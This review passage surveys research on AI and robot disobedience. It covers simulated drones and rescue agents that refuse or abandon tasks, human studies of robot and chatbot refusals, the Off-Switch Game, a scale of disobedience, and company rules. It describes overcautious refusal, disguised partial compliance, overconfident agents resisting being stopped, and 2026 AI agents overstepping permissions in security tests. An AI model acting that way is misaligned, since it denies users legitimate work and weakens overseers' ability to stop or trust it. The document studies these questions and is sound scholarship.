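They also question how far avoiding a hazard zone counts as rebellion, since a programmer could make it a safety constraint for the planner. Their example of more clearly rebellious behaviour is a drone that concludes it must enter a forbidden zone to avoid a crash. In most of the test, the adaptive drone took a different route but still did what the user asked.

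The agent comes closer to refusing in Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' second simulation, a game in which a player sends a character to collect gold. The character, which they describe as cowardly, has a directive to avoid monsters, so it goes around them where possible and abandons the task if one is on the gold. It collected the most gold and never died, while the compliant character died in more than half the episodes.

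A simulated user chose destinations at random in both settings, so the experiments provide no evidence about how a real user would react to a detour or an abandoned task. People also had to write the directives and repair procedures. The agent can test whether a directive has been violated, but it can't reason about why the directive exists or whether it should apply. If a situation violates two directives, the agent arbitrarily chooses one to address. It also lacks the transparency, justification and user control that Mirsky, Shapiro and Rahwan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, want from machines that disobey.

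### When obligations conflict

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026), by the same team, addresses conflicts between obligations. It simulates a rescue vehicle whose user assigns it one person to save. The vehicle may come across other people who need rescue, and a rule forbids it to enter hazard zones.

They compared five agents. The "amoral" agent pursues only the assigned rescue and ignores the rule. The "utilitarian" agent also picks up people nearby when this increases its utility score. The "deontic" agent pursues the assigned rescue but obeys the rule. The "utilitarian-deontic" agent picks up others and obeys the rule. The "dutiful" agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned person.

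In one example, the user assigns the vehicle to rescue John. It could pick up Sheila on the way, but the detour would make it too late for John. The utilitarian-deontic agent goes to Sheila anyway, and John's deadline passes. The dutiful agent leaves Sheila behind, reaches John and then picks up another person, Max.

The team ran every agent through the same 1,000 random scenarios, each with five people to rescue and five hazard zones on a 20×20 grid. In one version, entering a hazard square took six units of time instead of one. In the other it took no extra time, although it still broke the rule. These were the results without the time penalty:

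| Agent | Picks up others | Obeys the hazard rule | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent completed far more assigned rescues than the utilitarian-deontic agent and saved more people on average (1.54 against 1.36). Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute the higher completion rate to the dutiful agent's commitment to the assigned person. That is probably mostly right, but the dutiful agent could also make only one extra rescue per mission, a limit the other agent did not have. The experiment does not separate the effects of the commitment and the limit.

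The utilitarian agents' poor results are weak evidence about utilitarianism. The agents add 50 points for picking someone up and subtract 100 for a death, but they calculate the score only up to the moment of the pick-up. If the detour to Sheila takes five units of time, it adds 50 points and subtracts five. The agents don't count John's death if it happens after Sheila is on board. An agent that looked further ahead would count it, and might make many of the same choices as the dutiful agent without any special commitment to the person its user had named.

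Obeying the hazard rule can also reduce the number of rescues. Without the time penalty, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic and dutiful agents failed in nearly a fifth of them. The hazard zones can cover up to a fifth of the map, so most of the people they failed to rescue were probably inside a zone, where an agent that never breaks the rule cannot go. With the penalty, avoiding the zones saved time, and the deontic agent completed 81.3 per cent of assigned rescues, compared with 72.6 per cent for the amoral agent.

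The simulated vehicle's hazard rule is absolute, like the Nao robot's rule about unsafe goals, and it can make the vehicle abandon the person its user sent it to save. Leaving someone in a fire may sometimes be right, for instance if the vehicle would be destroyed and could then save nobody, but the vehicle does not weigh that risk against the person's life.

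## How people respond to refusal, and who has the last word

The simulated drones and rescue vehicles never refused a real person. Experiments with people have measured whether they give way when a machine objects, whether they like or trust it afterwards, and whether they think it was right to refuse. These responses can differ, because someone may give way to a robot they think is wrong, or agree with a refusal and still resent it.

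### Whether people give way

Briggs and Scheutz published the main experiments on whether people give way to a robot's refusal in 2014, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*. Participants believed they were testing a robot's ability to understand speech. They gave orders to a Nao, the model used in the ledge demonstration, and the robot could knock down three towers of drinks cans. Shortly after each participant came in, the robot put the last can on the red tower and expressed pride in its work.

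The robot objected only when a participant told it to knock down the red tower. It first replied, "But I just built the red tower." If the participant repeated the order, it pleaded that it had worked hard, and at the third order it knelt and sobbed. At the fourth it shuffled over with its head down and obeyed. About half the participants who met these protests left the red tower standing, whereas nobody did in a comparison group whose robot did not protest.

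The researchers then varied the robot to find out what was affecting people. It made no difference whether the protesting robot had built the tower itself. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference in how people behaved towards a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot. A year later, *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) compared spoken protests with the same words on a laptop screen. It recruited 53 students at Tufts and analysed results from 42, because technical faults spoiled the other sessions.

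Eight of the 21 people who heard the protests spared the red tower, compared with 11 of the 21 who read them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Briggs and colleagues interpreted a further analysis as suggesting that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, even though more of the people who read the protests spared the tower. Their study had no group without a protest, so the evidence that protest itself works comes from the 2014 comparison.

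According to the 2021 review by Briggs and colleagues, between a third and a half of participants across the series ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. The rest insisted, often after first sending the robot to another tower. Participants gave up very little by sparing the tower, though the experimenters had said that knocking down more towers would make a better test. An operator with urgent supplies to deliver would have more reason to insist.

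The robot also gave a poor reason for its protest. It claimed to be attached to some cans, not that there was any danger, and a hidden experimenter was controlling it. The experiments show that a machine can change people's minds by protesting, but the people who gave way did not do so because the robot had better information or judgement. The same tactics might work for a drone whose goal was to save its battery.

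### Liking, trust and satisfaction

People also react to how a machine refuses. Jackson, Wen and Williams, in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), started from "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. A refusal on moral grounds threatens face by expressing disapproval. They predicted that the best refusal would match the seriousness of the request.

Fifty-eight people in the United States watched videos in which a humanoid robot called Pepper is teaching two students the board game Battleship when one leaves the room. The other student asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper answers with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

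The rebuke seemed much too harsh for the hint but about right for the wallet. The mild question suited the hint, and there was weak evidence that it was too mild for the wallet. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues concluded that an unsure robot should err towards the gentler reply. That keeps the robot likeable, but a reply that is too gentle might leave someone thinking that looking in the wallet was a minor matter.

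More recent work suggests that people trust a robot more when it refuses an obviously dangerous order than when it complies. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, gave 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, ten short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. The robot complies, refuses and expresses concern that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Trust averaged 2.84 on a seven-point scale for compliance, 6.11 for refusals that expressed concern and 6.20 for refusals that offered an alternative.

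Every order in the study was clearly risky, so the robot was never wrong to refuse. The ratings therefore don't show how much trust a robot loses by refusing a sound order, which an operator with a cautious drone would want to know.

Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulation in which software agents gain or lose a human partner's trust. One trained agent refused 19.2 times per episode, and 78 per cent of those refusals were justified. A simpler program based on the ratings refused 10.8 times, with 87 per cent justified. The trained agent made about three times as many unjustified refusals but ended with much higher simulated trust, 0.98 against 0.52. It also caused far less harm, which probably explains some of the gap. But the trust formula gives credit for an explained refusal whether or not it was justified, and real people might lose patience.

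People respond less favorably when language models refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to judge 3,840 chatbot replies. Each participant played users with innocent and malicious motives. For example, a user asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book or someone looking for material to offend a particular group.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing a malicious user. Among the refusals, they disliked a flat "I can't answer that" most. They preferred partial compliance, Zheng and colleagues' term for a reply that gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on. It lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine language models the team tested seldom used it, and the reward models that developers use to train such systems often scored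 it low.

However, partial compliance has a serious drawback in that the answers used in this study are deliberately vague and never disclose that the model is withholding something. A humorist might not realise that a fuller answer exists, and so would not explain why they wanted it. In their 2021 review, Briggs and colleagues had already warned against robots that appear to accept a request and then don't carry it out, because this may be deceptive and gives people a false idea of what the robot does. A model could offer the same general information and also say what it was leaving out, but the study did not test how much of the advantage would remain.

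Satisfaction can be a misleading measure even when there is no moral issue. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users were most satisfied with genuine answers but preferred hallucinations (answers that a model has made up) to refusals. When refusals were infrequent, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, users who met refusals were slightly less satisfied overall than those who met none. A company that trained a model only to please users would have a reason to let it invent answers.

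### Whether people think the refusal is right

Jackson and colleagues also asked whether it would have been permissible for Pepper to do what the student wanted. Participants considered giving a hint much more acceptable than looking in the wallet. Whether the robot responded with a question or a rebuke affected how harsh and likeable it seemed, but had no meaningful effect on how acceptable participants thought it would be to comply.

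In the chatbot study, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that the type of reply strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after accounting for the user's motive. One possible reason for the difference is that Pepper never did what the student asked, whereas some of the chatbots complied fully. Seeing a system comply may make compliance seem acceptable. Jackson and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result, since neither of Pepper's replies implied that it was willing to comply.

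If a system's behaviour shapes people's sense of what it ought to do, their approval or annoyance is weak evidence of whether a refusal was right. In the chatbot study, participants playing malicious users reacted worse to refusals than those playing innocent users, but a refusal that frustrates someone with harmful intentions may be working as intended.

### The Off-Switch Game

The herbicide drones that Boggs and colleagues simulated could still refuse after a person heard their objection and insisted. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked on the opposite problem of how to make a machine accept being stopped. They spoke about a machine's off switch at the 2017 workshop and analysed the problem with Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

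A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot does not know which. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait. In the simplest version the human knows U, so they let the robot go ahead if the action is good and switch it off if the action is bad. Waiting is then at least as good as the better of the other two choices:

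E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0.

For example, suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a reliable human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

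Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. The type of mistake matters too. Waiting is worth 2, the same as acting without asking, if the human approves everything, and 0 if the human stops everything.

The robot waits because it is uncertain whether the action is good. If it were sure, it would gain nothing by asking, and any chance of human error would be a reason not to ask. An overconfident robot would therefore be the least inclined to let someone stop it.

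### Declining an order and refusing to stop

In the off-switch game, the robot is about to act and the human can stop it. But when a robot refuses an order, the human wants something done and the robot prevents it by doing nothing. Switching off a robot that won't fetch a package doesn't get the package fetched. Because an off switch lets people stop a robot but not make it act, a robot could refuse many orders and still let people stop it whenever they liked.

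A robot's ability to refuse orders conflicts with people having the last word when the order is to stop. If the robot can refuse that order, people can't rely on being able to switch it off. Requiring robots to obey every stop order would solve this, but a robot guide that stopped at once halfway across a road might put its owner in danger. It could continue to the kerb first, but then nobody could stop it immediately if it had misread the traffic.

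The case for rebel agents conflicts with the game's assumption that the human knows what the action is worth. The drone operator, for example, did not know this because the map was out of date. In the worked example, if the operator were wrong half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to act without asking.

But the robot can often improve the human's decision by reporting what it has seen. If the report cuts the chance of error from 0.5 to 0.1, waiting becomes worth 5. This favours an agent that objects, explains itself and then lets the person decide. It supports overruling the person only when there is no time to explain or the agent has good reason to think explaining won't help. The agent also has to estimate how often the person is wrong, and a robot with a faulty sensor could easily attribute its own mistake to the person.

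The person may also have information that the agent lacks. In their 2021 review, Briggs and colleagues rewrite Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot gets stuck between an order to collect selenium and the need to protect itself. In their version, the robot reports that vapours at the site will probably damage it. The engineer replies that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes. The robot's objection gives the engineer a chance to supply the missing fact, and the engineer still makes the final decision.

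### How far disobedience could go

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky adapts the levels used for self-driving vehicles into a scale of autonomy and describes what disobedience could mean at each level.

| Level | Example of the agent | Possible disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | A factory arm with a fixed routine | None, though a fault may look like refusal |
| L1: support | A grammar checker | Corrects a legal document after the user dismisses the suggestion |
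| L2: occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner | Refuses to continue because a small animal is in the way |
| L3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot | Pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot | Enters a restricted zone in an emergency |
| L5: full autonomy | A system that runs a farm | Switches the farm to a type of plant outside its mission |

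A guide dog that won't cross a dangerous road is at L2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at L3. The L1 example fits badly, because Mirsky also says that at L1 the user decides whether to accept a correction.

The change at L4 is bigger because the warehouse robot does something its rules forbid, while the vacuum cleaner declines to do something. People can usually respond to a refusal by finding another way to do the job, but they may have no chance to respond to an unauthorised action until it is over.

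Mirsky proposes three conditions for early research: the agent should have a lasting mission and share its human teammates' objectives, designers should clearly define the limits within which it can act alone, and human designers should keep ultimate control. Mirsky also considers transparent reasoning and explainable overrides essential for trust. The L5 example, a farm system that rejects its mission, seems to break the first condition, so L5 marks how far the idea could extend rather than what these conditions would permit.

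The third condition gives the last word to designers, who are often not the people giving the orders. For example, a patient can't adjust the threshold at which a surgical robot overrides the surgeon. Mirsky warns that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey by getting it to override its own safeguards, and suggests a second layer of protection around that ability.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

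Companies that build language models have written rules on these questions. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may decline a task it judges sufficiently unethical, even when Anthropic requests it. The company compares this to being a "conscientious objector". Claude can raise concerns, propose an alternative or refuse to take part, but it must not express disagreement through deception or sabotage, or by resisting shutdown or retraining.

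The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on rank than Anthropic's approach does. OpenAI's own rules come above developers' instructions, which come above users', and a model should decline a request that conflicts with a higher-ranking rule. OpenAI also rules out independent goals such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing morality. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for the model's own judgement, which could help in unforeseen cases but makes refusals harder to predict.

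Anthropic expects Claude to make clear when it is not helping, though it need not always say why. OpenAI expects a model to make its best effort or indicate where it has not. Either rule would rule out the disguised partial compliance that participants in the chatbot study preferred to other kinds of refusal.

Both sets of rules also distinguish declining a task from exceeding one's permission. In 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes them as overstepping limits in pursuit of assigned tasks. The agents were not refusing those tasks, so training them to refuse less would not have addressed the problem.

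### An agent's reasons and an institution's response

An agent's belief that it was right to disobey does not settle how others should treat what it did. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the agent's decision from the response of an institution that monitors and enforces the rules. They define disobedience as intentionally breaking a rule, and distinguish four types:

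| Type | Example | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Punish it and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the breach but waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to promote breast self-examination | Punish them, but record the protest as a reason to review the rule |
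| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off | Punish it and ignore it when considering reform |

The robot guide dog that stays put on a green light is also a justified exception to the rule of obedience. The institution still records that the robot broke the rule. If the institution rewrote the rule to allow the refusal, it would have no record of how often the robot overrode its owner.

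The institution also has to check the agent's explanation against evidence such as sensor logs. Camera images could support a waiver for the drone that keeps its crate. If the institution can't validate the claim, it treats the refusal as direct disobedience by default. That would discourage a drone from falsely reporting people to save its battery, but it could also penalise one whose camera failed after it had made the right decision.

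Slavkovik and colleagues model the agent's own decision separately. Each reason has one weight for how strongly it supports an option and another for how strongly it counts against the alternative. In their example, an activist compares open protest with obeying the ban. The reasons against obeying total 5 and those for obeying total 4, so protest is required. If the activist gave one more point to avoiding a ban, the totals would be equal, and protest would be acceptable but no longer required.

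Slavkovik and colleagues assigned these weights for illustration and did not test the system. In their design, the institution doesn't have to know or share the agent's weights. It judges the conduct, the stated reason and the evidence, and can punish even an agent that sincerely concluded it had to disobey.
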